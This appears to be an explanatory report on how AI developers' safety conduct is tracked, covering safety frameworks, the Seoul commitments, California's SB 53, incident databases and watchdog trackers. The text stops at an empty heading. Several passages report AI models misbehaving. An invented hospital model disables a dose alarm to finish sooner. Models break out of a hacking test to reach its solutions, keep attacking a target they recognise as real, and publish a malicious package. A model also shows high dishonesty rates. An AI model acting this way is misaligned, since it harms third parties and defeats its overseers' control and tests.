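# Public records of safety-relevant misconduct by AI developers

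## What counts as safety-relevant misconduct by an AI developer?

Public records of safety-relevant misconduct by AI developers are lists, databases and reports that document what AI companies did, or failed to do, about safety. An entry might describe a company that released a model before finishing its tests, departed from its own safety policy, or did not disclose an accident for months. Misconduct here means a decision or omission by a company that bears on safety and falls short of a stated standard: a law, the company's own commitment, its public statements, or accepted industry practice. If the standard is a specific written rule or promise, the misconduct is a breach. Misconduct therefore includes more than lawbreaking, and much of the argument over these records is about what else should count.

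### What companies have promised

The companies in question are mostly frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Some of the law's duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million.

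Many frontier developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company tests its models for and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies with one. Most frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability or bad behaviour at which the company has committed to a stated response. OpenAI, for instance, sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at the point where a model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's framework allows it to develop such a model but not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, the framework requires safeguards during development too. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained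 conditions for halting a release, and eight contained conditions for halting development.

A company reports a model's tests and safeguards in a system card, which it publishes with the model. Some companies say "model card", and both names appear in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). An outsider can compare what the company said it would do in its framework with what it reports having done in the system card.

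Many of the frameworks follow from voluntary commitments that the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies had agreed to them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, and four more joined later. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. Each was also to assess risks before deployment, set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it chose those thresholds, and state what it would do if a risk reached one. "In the extreme", the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold.

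The commitments are useful to anyone keeping a record because they set a deadline and require thresholds clear enough for someone to tell whether a model has crossed them. However, companies may let their approach "evolve" if they publicly explain the change and their reasons, and they may withhold commercially sensitive details if disclosure would harm them more than it would benefit society. The commitments contain no penalty, though outside groups track who has complied. Six of the sixteen original signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) do not appear on METR's list of companies with a framework, which dates from nineteen months after the summit. That list reflects one organisation's view of what counts as such a policy, so a company's absence from it is a reason to investigate rather than proof of a broken promise.

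### A harm, a near miss and a decision

When people discuss AI going wrong, they often do not distinguish between the harm an AI system causes, the harm it nearly causes, and the company decisions behind either.

OECD's *Name it to tame it* reserves the term "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights or damage to property. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard". In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) instead define a hazard as a flaw in the system, which can exist without any event occurring. They count both harmful events and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, as incidents. A near miss is therefore an incident under their definitions but only a hazard under the OECD's. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*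 (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the boundary between realised incidents and near misses among the field's unsolved problems, and legal definitions of reportable incidents differ again.

All these definitions start from an event and its effects, and they include a company's decision only as a possible cause of the event. To see what this leaves out, suppose a company named Ferrant sells a model that helps hospital pharmacies prepare prescriptions.

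- As a harm: on 3 June the model switched off a dose alarm to finish its task sooner, and a patient received ten times the right dose and spent a week in intensive care.
- As a near miss: on 3 June the model switched off a dose alarm to finish its task sooner, and a pharmacist noticed the wrong dose and threw the bag away.
- As a decision: on 12 May Ferrant's head of product released the model with the tests on alarms half finished, although the company's safety framework promised to complete them before any release.

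The account of 12 May would be the same whatever happened on 3 June, even if the model had never been connected to an alarm. Misconduct doesn't always cause harm, so nobody can compile a record of conduct just by working back from a list of harms. Harm can also occur without misconduct by the developer. If Ferrant had finished every test and found nothing, and the hospital had then connected the alarm wrongly, the patient would be just as ill but Ferrant would have done nothing wrong. An incident database would still list that case, but a conduct catalogue, meaning a public list of things companies did or failed to do, would not.

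### A test for inclusion

A workable test for including something in a conduct catalogue is whether it was an identifiable decision or omission by the company, had a bearing on safety, and fell short of a standard.

The decision needs an actor and a date, or at least a period. "Ferrant released the model on 12 May" meets this requirement, but "Ferrant has a poor safety culture" does not. Omissions are harder to date because there is no event to record. The date usually comes from a deadline or a release, such as the day a company released a model without a system card.

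Misconduct must bear on safety to count, which excludes ordinary business disputes such as overcharging. Some cases are harder to classify. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard that rates companies against fixed criteria at a given date, records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Those are identifiable decisions, but whether they belong under safety or under the ethics of war is open to argument, so an entry on them has to include reasons for its classification.

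Whether conduct counts as misconduct depends mostly on the standard used to judge it. Without a standard, an entry in a public record shows only that its compiler disapproved of a decision. Compilers can use four kinds of standard, each a weaker basis for judgment than the one before.

**Law.** A law binds a company whether or not the company agrees with it, and a court can settle what it means. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that what counts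 as a violation remains unclear. Conduct that looks unlawful to an outsider may also turn out to be lawful. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents that companies left out of their filings, notes that a missing incident does not establish a breach of duty, because courts decide whether an omission misled investors.

One test of misconduct is whether a company broke its own commitment. A company can hardly call a rule it wrote unfair, but it also interprets the rule and can rewrite it. In 2025 xAI published a framework with a 50% threshold for dishonesty on MASK, a test of whether a model states things it does not believe. The following week it announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, whose model card reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* treats this as a violation. xAI did not directly acknowledge one. In the model card,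 it argued that the result raised no serious concern at present because the model was for coding and xAI did not expect wide use of it as a general assistant. xAI could also point to the framework's wording, which, as METR quotes it, describes thresholds that the company "may utilize". Such wording is common. Stelling and colleagues found "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached even to serious steps such as pausing development, and concluded that this vagueness makes it hard to determine whether a company has kept its commitments.

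Developers also revise their safety policies, so an entry that alleges a breach has to cite the version in force on the day of the decision. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework, citing what it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of use. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, some measures that Anthropic had earlier promised to take by itself became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0 was released.

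**Public statements.** Interviews, posts and testimony are looser still, because the first dispute is over whether the speaker promised anything. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute judged that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match how those companies do business and lobby. The reviewers may be right, but a gap between a reassuring tone and a business decision is hard to date, and a company can always answer that its chief executive was expressing a hope. Entries based on public statements are easier to defend when the statement is factual and specific, such as a claim to have finished a test.

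The weakest ground for calling something misconduct is that it departs from what other companies usually do. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted this with leading developers' usual practice. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called it "reckless". But Google and OpenAI had also released models before the system cards were ready, so leading developers did not follow the practice consistently. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he did not give results. xAI did not answer questions about whether a system card existed.

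Besides departing from custom, xAI's omission may have breached the Seoul commitments, which the company had signed. They include a promise to report publicly on what models can do and where their limits lie. The breach is contestable because the text sets no date for such reports. From January 2026, a developer releasing a model above California's computing threshold must publish a report before or at release, and a system card meets this requirement. An entry should rest on the firmest standard that applied at the time and identify that standard.

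### Risky decisions that break no rule

Some decisions look dangerous but breach no standard. If Ferrant's framework had not included a promise to finish testing, the release on 12 May would have been just as risky but would not have been a breach. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai), and a company without a framework cannot violate one. A catalogue limited to breaches would therefore treat the companies that promise most the most harshly. It would also reward companies for weakening their promises. The institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached danger, so a release that would once have broken a pledge may now break none.

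Accepted practice closes part of the gap. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislature describes publishing a framework as a best practice that the major developers had already established, so a compiler can cite that finding against a company that has no framework. A compiler can also cite the Seoul promise against Z.ai and Mistral. The institute urged Mistral, too, to publish a full framework. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral responded to the index in general terms, saying that the approach penalises open models and that users of those models can build in the safety controls they need.

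Some decisions still have no standard to be judged against. It is probably better to list these separately from misconduct, labelled as risky decisions that no existing rule covers. Listing them as misconduct would accuse the company without identifying a rule it had broken. Leaving them out would keep lawmakers from seeing where rules are missing, which is what they most need to see. Some readers will treat the separate list as an accusation anyway.

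### What a record is for

One purpose of a public record of misconduct is to hold companies to account. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of safety frameworks, says the idea did not depend on ironclad commitments, only on its being embarrassing to fall short. Falling short is only embarrassing if somebody notices. Lawmakers and regulators want the same facts so that they can see new risks in time to respond, which *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) lists among the goals of reporting. The record also matters to customers, who may inherit a company's liabilities when they build on its models, and to staff, who may want to know what sort of employer they have.

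Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and found that few try to serve both learning from errors and accountability, because the two goals "often point toward opposing design choices". Their model of a system built for learning is the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system and removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), international aviation rules similarly require near misses to be investigated without blame. However, this approach does not always work in other industries. When American railways copied the NASA system, only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

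Most of the incidents available to learn from are near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents had caused no harm. A conduct catalogue is poorly suited to collecting near misses because it names companies and invites blame, which gives them strong reason to stay silent. Near misses inside companies therefore need a separate, confidential reporting channel. The other purposes also conflict, though less severely. A legislator comparing several years needs stable categories, while a customer choosing a model this month needs the latest news. Details that would help someone considering a job at a company may also identify the employee who supplied them.

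Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at the foundation Open Philanthropy, sketched an organisation to do this work in a 2025 personal list of ten projects Hazell wanted more people to take up. The "AI lab monitor" would be independent, and might be a single very able person. It would track how companies test their models, which safeguards they put in place, whether they follow their frameworks, how they plan to handle a period of rapid AI progress, and how they govern themselves. It would regularly publish analysis on particular topics and perhaps a quarterly scorecard. Hazell wanted such a monitor because a small change of wording in a safety policy can matter a great deal and may be buried in a long technical report.

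The monitor would start small. In its first months, it would set up feeds to catch new blog posts, papers and job advertisements, write a few short analyses to find out what readers use, get to know current and former employees, and build an audience through a newsletter, a website or contacts with journalists. Hazell acknowledged that others were already doing similar work.

Another project on the list would watch AI agents for misbehaviour in ordinary use and keep a public database of cases, so Hazell too separated the conduct of systems from that of companies. The company monitor was meant both to help companies improve and to keep them accountable, and Wei and Heim's findings give some reason to doubt that one body can do both well. However, the proposal has an advantage in the hard case, because Hazell wanted the monitor to document safety-relevant decisions in general, including good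 ones. The monitor could therefore record a decision when the company makes it, before anyone works out which standard, if any, it failed.

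## What do AI incident databases record, and what do they leave out?

Unlike Hazell's monitor, which would start with companies' decisions, the main public AI incident databases start with harm. They include a company's decision only if someone can connect it to an injury, a loss or a near miss.

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the best known of these databases, the AI Incident Database. Its founder, McGregor (2026), recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* starting work on it in late 2018 to give AI a shared record of past failures like the one aviation already had. By late November 2026, the highest incident number on the database's *Large language model developers* page had reached 1836. The total number of incidents may be lower, because editors merge duplicates and retire the spare numbers.

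### How a report becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database contains reports and incidents. A report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident is the editors' own short, numbered account of an event, and it may have dozens of reports attached. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules, which date from 1 October 2026. To see how they work, suppose that a local newspaper covers the overdose of 3 June in the invented case of Ferrant, the company whose model switched off a dose alarm.

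Anyone can submit an article through a web form, and the AI Incident Database's *About* page encourages people to submit when in doubt. The form asks for the article's address, title, author, date and full text, and whether it describes an incident or an "issue", meaning a hazard or concern without a qualifying event. The second category exists because submissions that failed the harm test had piled up in the review queue, as McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. The editors find much of the material themselves. The database names only two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and McGregor, and credits Atherton with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93.

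An editor then checks for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. The editor also judges whether the system helped to cause the harm, by considering whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

The overdose qualifies for inclusion. So does a case where a pharmacist noticed the wrong dose, because near harm counts if something outside the system prevented the injury. If the model's own safeguard had stopped the dose, the editors would usually leave the case out. Incident 1374 is a real example of near harm. A purportedly AI-generated sepsis alert reportedly almost led to a dialysis patient receiving potentially inappropriate intravenous fluids, but a clinician intervened.

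Next, the editor checks whether the event is already in the database. A second article about the overdose, a lawsuit over it or a regulator's inquiry into it counts as another report on the same incident. A second overdose at another hospital, with the same model, a similar cause and similar harm, is a "variant". An event that differs in some important way becomes a new incident.

For a new incident the editor writes a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters, then fills in who did what:

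- alleged developer: Ferrant
- alleged deployer: the hospital
- alleged harmed or nearly harmed party: the patient, normally as a class ("hospital patients") and not by name
- implicated system: Ferrant's model

The AI Incident Database uses the word "alleged" because its editors do not judge whether the claims are true. The editors are also not allowed to guess who developed a system from the style of its output or from which company leads the market. A company involved in an incident can submit its own account through a response form on the site.

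Classification is the last step and covers only some of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. One scheme sorts incidents by type of harm and another by technical cause. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) reviewed more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had labels from the first scheme and 188 from the second.

Suppose investigators discover months later that Ferrant released the model on 12 May with its tests half finished. Under the guide, the editors treat the discovery as another report on the existing incident. They keep the entry's date of 3 June and rewrite the description only if the discovery changes what is known about the essential event, the harm or the part AI played. Ferrant's decision might therefore appear only in an attached article, even if it is the most important fact in the case.

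### What the editors find difficult

Many real cases are less clear-cut than Ferrant's. Paeth and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and also when the harm ended, since many of the children went into foster care. An editor could defend recording the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

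Repeated incidents cause similar problems, because a regulator may open a single investigation into more than a dozen car crashes without publishing the details an editor would need to tell them apart. Other harms have no obvious victim. YouTube's recommendations reportedly steered election-fraud content towards people who already doubted the result, but it is hard to say that any one viewer was harmed. The editors include such cases and admit that they are the hardest to analyse.

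Incident records are often incomplete because the editors work from public sources, which rarely describe how a system was set up or how many people it affected. Paeth and colleagues don't expect mandatory reporting to solve this completely, because a company may not have kept the logs.

Because the database has so few editors, their research interests also shape what it contains. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added between May and July 2026. About fifteen concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton had searched the local press there and worked backwards. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. By Atherton's count, the editors had added 109 incidents in the previous three months and 108 in the three months before that, but this growth calls for the same caution because some of it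 comes from catching up on old news. Atherton told TIME that all the reporting in the world is "a fraction of the lived realities" of people who experience AI harms.

### News sorted by machine

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy, has a much larger collection because it uses language models to sort news reports. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says the monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them by event. About 1,000 events a day involve AI. A small model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents (AI led to actual harm), hazards (it plausibly could) or unrelated. The models then label the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label. The methodology page gives around ten new entries a day in one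 place and thirty in another. Even the lower figure is about six times the AI Incident Database's recent rate.

In mid-September 2026, the OECD's *AIM* page showed about 17,629 incidents and hazards. A version of the page whose newest entry was two days later showed about 17,048. The count may have fallen because the OECD is relabelling entries from before November 2024.

The OECD does not verify the articles, and the model's labels can be odd. The monitor prints the model's reasons next to each entry, and these mention a further category, "complementary information", for news about the response to an earlier event. Yet the monitor lists Iowa's plan for spending money from a settlement with Meta over harm to teenagers as an incident. The AI Incident Database would attach that story to the original harm. Two of the monitor's hazards, both dated 12 September 2026, seem to concern the same news: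 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly agreed that AI development should slow down for safety. The model labelled both as hazards because the articles discussed future dangers. A tally of hazards by company would therefore count the proposed slowdown against Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly twice.

### A wider repository and a second look at the same cases

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found only a handful of significant AI incident databases. One alternative to the AI Incident Database is the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository, which indexes similar public reports by different methods. Its name includes controversies, which need not involve an injury, so a public dispute over a company's decision seems to fall within its scope. But the name also includes algorithms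 and automation in general, so a reader interested in frontier developers would have to pick the relevant cases out of a much broader collection.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database (1,600 of them, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*) and uses a language model to classify each by cause, type of risk and severity of harm. These classifications can reveal patterns in the database, but the tracker has no inclusion rule of its own, so it cannot contain anything that the database's editors rejected.

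Some classifications are more reliable than others. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares how two expert reviewers and eight language models classified the same ten incidents. The two reviewers' agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All eight models did clearly better on cause, a category that includes whether a harm arose before or after a system's release. The tracker's figures on timing therefore deserve more trust than its figures on severity, although ten incidents is a very small sample.

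### Why rules based on harm miss decisions

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that no more than a few percent of incidents in any year arose before deployment, and an earlier version of the tracker put the overall share at 2%. The share of harms that began with something the developer did before release may be higher, because the model classifies incidents from the reports. A journalist covering an overdose seldom knows whether the developer had finished its tests, so the model can easily classify harm that began with rushed testing as arising "after deployment."

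The name of the developer is often missing too. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Alleged Developers*, based on an earlier version of the data, found that the developer was unknown in almost half of incidents. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents, and the victim of a deepfake scam usually cannot tell which company's tool the scammer used. The editors are right not to guess, but an entry that names no developer is no use in a catalogue of developer conduct.

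The inclusion test creates the larger gap. Ferrant's release of 12 May was a specific event with an identifiable AI system, and there might be excellent evidence for it. But the model had not yet done anything that day, so it could not have contributed to harm, and nobody had come close to injury. The guide excludes stories whose only connection to AI is the involvement of an AI company.

A broken promise doesn't qualify for the same reason. A developer can break one without hurting anyone, for example by releasing a model without a system card, as xAI did with Grok 4. When a developer withholds news of an accident, though, the accident itself may well qualify. If Ferrant had learned of the overdose in June and told nobody until September, the entry would still be dated 3 June, and the three months of silence might be mentioned in an optional editor's note.

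Editors could file some of these stories as issues, since half-finished tests suggest harm that has not yet occurred. But issues have no incident number, and only incidents have fields for developer and deployer, so a search of Ferrant's incidents would not find them.

The OECD's definition of a hazard is broader. It covers the development of AI systems as well as their use, so a half-tested release could qualify if the press reported it. The labels on each entry describe industries, types of harm and the people affected, but not the company responsible or the rule it broke. Breaking a law counts as harm in itself only if the law protects fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights, so a developer that failed to publish the safety framework SB 53 requires would probably not have caused an incident under the OECD's definition. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions,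 which could provide more information about developers' conduct.

None of this is carelessness. McGregor calls cataloguing incidents "a harm-centered activity", and the editors would have a less useful record of harm if they filled it with missing documents. (The focus on harm also helps explain why companies contribute so little, since a written account of harm can end up as evidence in a lawsuit.)

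### Company decisions in the 2026 entries

The database does include decisions by AI companies when they are associated with a harm. The clearest case is Incident 1375, which concerns a shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI said that the user later identified as the suspect had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. Its systems had reportedly flagged the chats, and the company had reviewed them and banned the account. OpenAI said it had not alerted the police because the chats did not show a credible, imminent threat. It reportedly contacted them after the attack.

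OpenAI's omission clearly bears on safety, and by late November its entry had 45 reports attached. It is in the database because of the shooting. If the user had never acted, there would have been no entry, even though OpenAI's choice would have been the same. In the roundup for that quarter, Atherton listed it among the risks of chatbots and AI companions.

A few other entries come close. In Incident 1487, which the editors added in 2026, victims' families and their lawyers reportedly allege that OpenAI failed to flag or escalate a user's chats before a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI denies responsibility, according to the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* page. Incident 1657 is an allegation that Anthropic copied song lyrics without permission to train its model Claude. It concerns a developer's decision, but has more to do with copyright than with safety. Among the 148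 incidents from May to July, the closest to a broken promise involves Montefiore Hospital, where AI-powered software allegedly replaced some nurses despite safeguards against AI in their contract. None of the 148 titles mentions unfinished safety tests, a departure from a safety framework or a missing system card.

Some of the additions are accidents during the companies' own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that models in an internal test of hacking ability had escaped through a weakness in the test's network boundary. They allegedly reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and accessed the solutions to the test there (Incident 1604). Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly broke into a real company whose web domain matched that of a fictional target, and in four runs it continued after recognising that the target was probably real (Incident 1627). Another Claude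 model reportedly published a malicious software package during an evaluation, and the package compromised a real security company (Incident 1628). An OpenAI research agent also reportedly compromised an internal chip-design server, in a case that seems to have stayed inside the company (Incident 1803).

These entries show that a rule based on harm can cover events inside a company's laboratory, but their titles and summaries mostly describe what the models did. Somebody at each company chose how to isolate the test, approved it and decided when to tell the people affected, but the database has no field for those decisions. In the Hugging Face case, it lists OpenAI as the developer, the deployer and one of the parties harmed.

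## Who already keeps public records of how AI companies behave?

Several records, much smaller than the incident databases, deal mainly with company decisions. Nonprofits and campaign groups keep most of them, and a single researcher built one of the earliest. They differ in who runs and pays for them, what counts as an entry, which sources the compilers accept, whether they include the company's reply, and whether anyone updates them.

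### Statements set beside actions

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024 as a one-person project. According to *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), Stein-Perlman collected actions that frontier developers could take to improve safety and evaluated some developers against them. Other pages on the site do not affect those ratings. In *AI companies' commitments* (2024), Stein-Perlman announced a list of the companies' promises on safety and extreme risks, and asked readers to send in any that were missing. Anyone who suspects a breach can use the list to check exactly what the company promised. Stein-Perlman also argued that companies should announce the good things they plan to do, because this makes them more likely to follow through.

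Six weeks later, in *New page: Integrity* (2024), Stein-Perlman announced a collection of "integrity incidents", cases where a company seemed to have lied, broken a promise or behaved in an underhand way. One section concerns Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements, which forbid signatories from criticising the company. A reader suggested adding a recent post on the subject by Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, so Stein-Perlman was getting leads from online forums as well as the press. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in July 2024 that the company was removing such terms from its standard agreements and would not enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns. Stein-Perlman had also planned to compare the companies, but lacked confidence in such broad judgments and dropped the idea.

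*Artificial Guarantees*, by the London-based campaign group ControlAI, uses a simpler format. Each entry pairs a statement, under "What They Say", with something that contradicts it, under "What They Do". In September 2025 there were eight different pairs, four about Anthropic and four about OpenAI. In one, OpenAI explains that it is a nonprofit so that it can "stay accountable to humanity as a whole". Under "What They Do", ControlAI notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told shareholders the company was considering becoming a for-profit corporation.

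The contrast is easy to grasp, but the entry describes only a change that OpenAI was considering and leaves out the outcome. OpenAI restructured in October 2025 under an agreement that left its nonprofit in control of the business. Several of the pairs also compare one statement with another, not with an action. ControlAI sets Altman's warning that AI could mean "lights out for all of us" against his later, milder remarks, but people can change their minds about a risk without breaking a promise. ControlAI includes no reply from either company.

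*The OpenAI Files* uses the same idea with better evidence. Two American watchdog nonprofits, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published it as a website in June 2025. It raises concerns about OpenAI's restructuring, its chief executive's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. It has more than 50 pages and 10,000 words, according to The Verge's *The OpenAI Files will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*.

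An entry in the Files may be a finding, a document or a quotation from a former OpenAI employee. One entry places two of the company's own statements under the headings "Then" and "Now". In March 2019, OpenAI wrote that it had designed its new company to put its mission ahead of returns for investors, and that it was committed to the mission "legally and personally". In December 2024, it announced a plan to turn that company into a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a public benefit. Because both statements are dated and come from OpenAI, the company could dispute the watchdogs' interpretation but could hardly dispute the quotations.

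Other entries rest on less direct sources. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, lists legal complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters among them, and notes that news outlets had already published much of the material. The publishers counted more than 200 sources, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Compiling these sources can show a pattern that separate stories don't, but it does little to confirm the claims. The doubts about Altman that the Files quote from two former executives, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, both come from one article in The Atlantic, so they don't count as two independent reports. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

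### Companies checked against a written text

The Midas Project also runs two records that cover more than one company. It started in early 2024 and describes itself as a tax-exempt nonprofit that relies on donations from the public. Most participants in its campaigns are volunteers.

The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker grades each of the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments on five components of the promise. The group announced the results in February 2025, nine days after the deadline (The Midas Project, 2025). Ten companies had not publicly fulfilled every component, and six of the sixteen signatories received an F.

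Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. The graders credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers, but found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete. If ten companies fell short, the other six presumably kept their promises, yet none of them got more than a B-. The grade therefore seems to combine whether a company kept its promise with how good its policy is. Someone who wants to allege a breach needs to know separately whether the company kept its promise.

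Watchtower, the Midas Project's other record, is a running list of changes to companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher in the Midas Project's newsletter, sorts recent entries by whether companies evaded the rules, ignored them or changed them. Many entries compare a particular model's system card with the company's framework. The compilers ask companies for their side, and when Google answered questions about one release, Gallagher reported the first reply and the follow-up.

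One entry under "changing the rules" is about Anthropic's policy documents and involves no model. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it, and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Gallagher objects that the detailed promises have no legal force, and that the compliance framework, which does, defines tiers of risk without binding Anthropic to any particular safeguard. Gallagher includes no reply from Anthropic on this point, but does quote its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, on the later loosening of the voluntary policy. Kaplan told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Nobody has shown that having two frameworks breaks a rule. The entry is useful because it shows which of Anthropic's promises the state can enforce, but it would fit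 better on a separate list of decisions that no rule forbids.

Two more records check OpenAI against a single contract. In October 2025, OpenAI and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set the conditions for OpenAI's restructuring. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year later, gives a verdict on each subject the agreement covers. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of Californian civic groups, probably compiled it. The report card quotes a letter its compilers sent to Bonta in May 2026, and the wording closely matches the letter that the coalition describes in EyesOnOpenAI's *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026).

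The entry on board governance is typical. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to find a second director to sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the for-profit's. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The compilers accept that this "Met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent", and suggest that OpenAI timed the appointment for good publicity. They link to the agreement, OpenAI's announcement and press coverage, but include no comment from the company. Nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards. That is a reasonable concern, but the agreement allowed it, so the complaint is as much about the terms Bonta accepted as about OpenAI's conduct.

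The entry on AI safety is less carefully written. According to its summary, OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring in October 2025. But according to the longer text below it, OpenAI dissolved those teams over roughly two years, starting well before the restructuring.

Lawyers and policy staff at two nonprofits, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, went through the same agreement clause by clause. In Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), they give each of twenty commitments a status. They call five "compliant" based on public information and eight "presumed compliant", which generally means that they know of no violation but cannot see the evidence. For example, the agreement gives a safety committee of the nonprofit's board a contractual right to approve the business's actions, but OpenAI has not published the contract. Three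 commitments are "potentially noncompliant", and the other four are partly met, uncertain or not yet due. Although they are critics of OpenAI, they note in the entries where public evidence is missing and do not treat its absence as a violation.

The two records can seem to contradict each other on OpenAI's mission. The Report Card faults OpenAI for having "Removed safety from its mission". Not For Private Gain marks the mission commitment as compliant, because OpenAI has announced no change to it since the restructuring. Both can be right, since the Report Card counts a change OpenAI made as part of the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain counts only later changes. An entry about changed wording therefore needs the dates of both versions.

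ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* uses software to track the published policies of 59 AI platforms and log each edit. One entry, *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026), records that on 24 May 2026 OpenAI removed three sentences about safety testing and real-world feedback from a web page and modified three others. ConductAtlas detected the edit the same day and rated it low in severity and neutral in direction. This method is quick and consistent, but an edited page cannot show whether OpenAI tested its models any differently afterwards. Finding that out requires reading system cards or talking to staff.

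### One company or the whole industry

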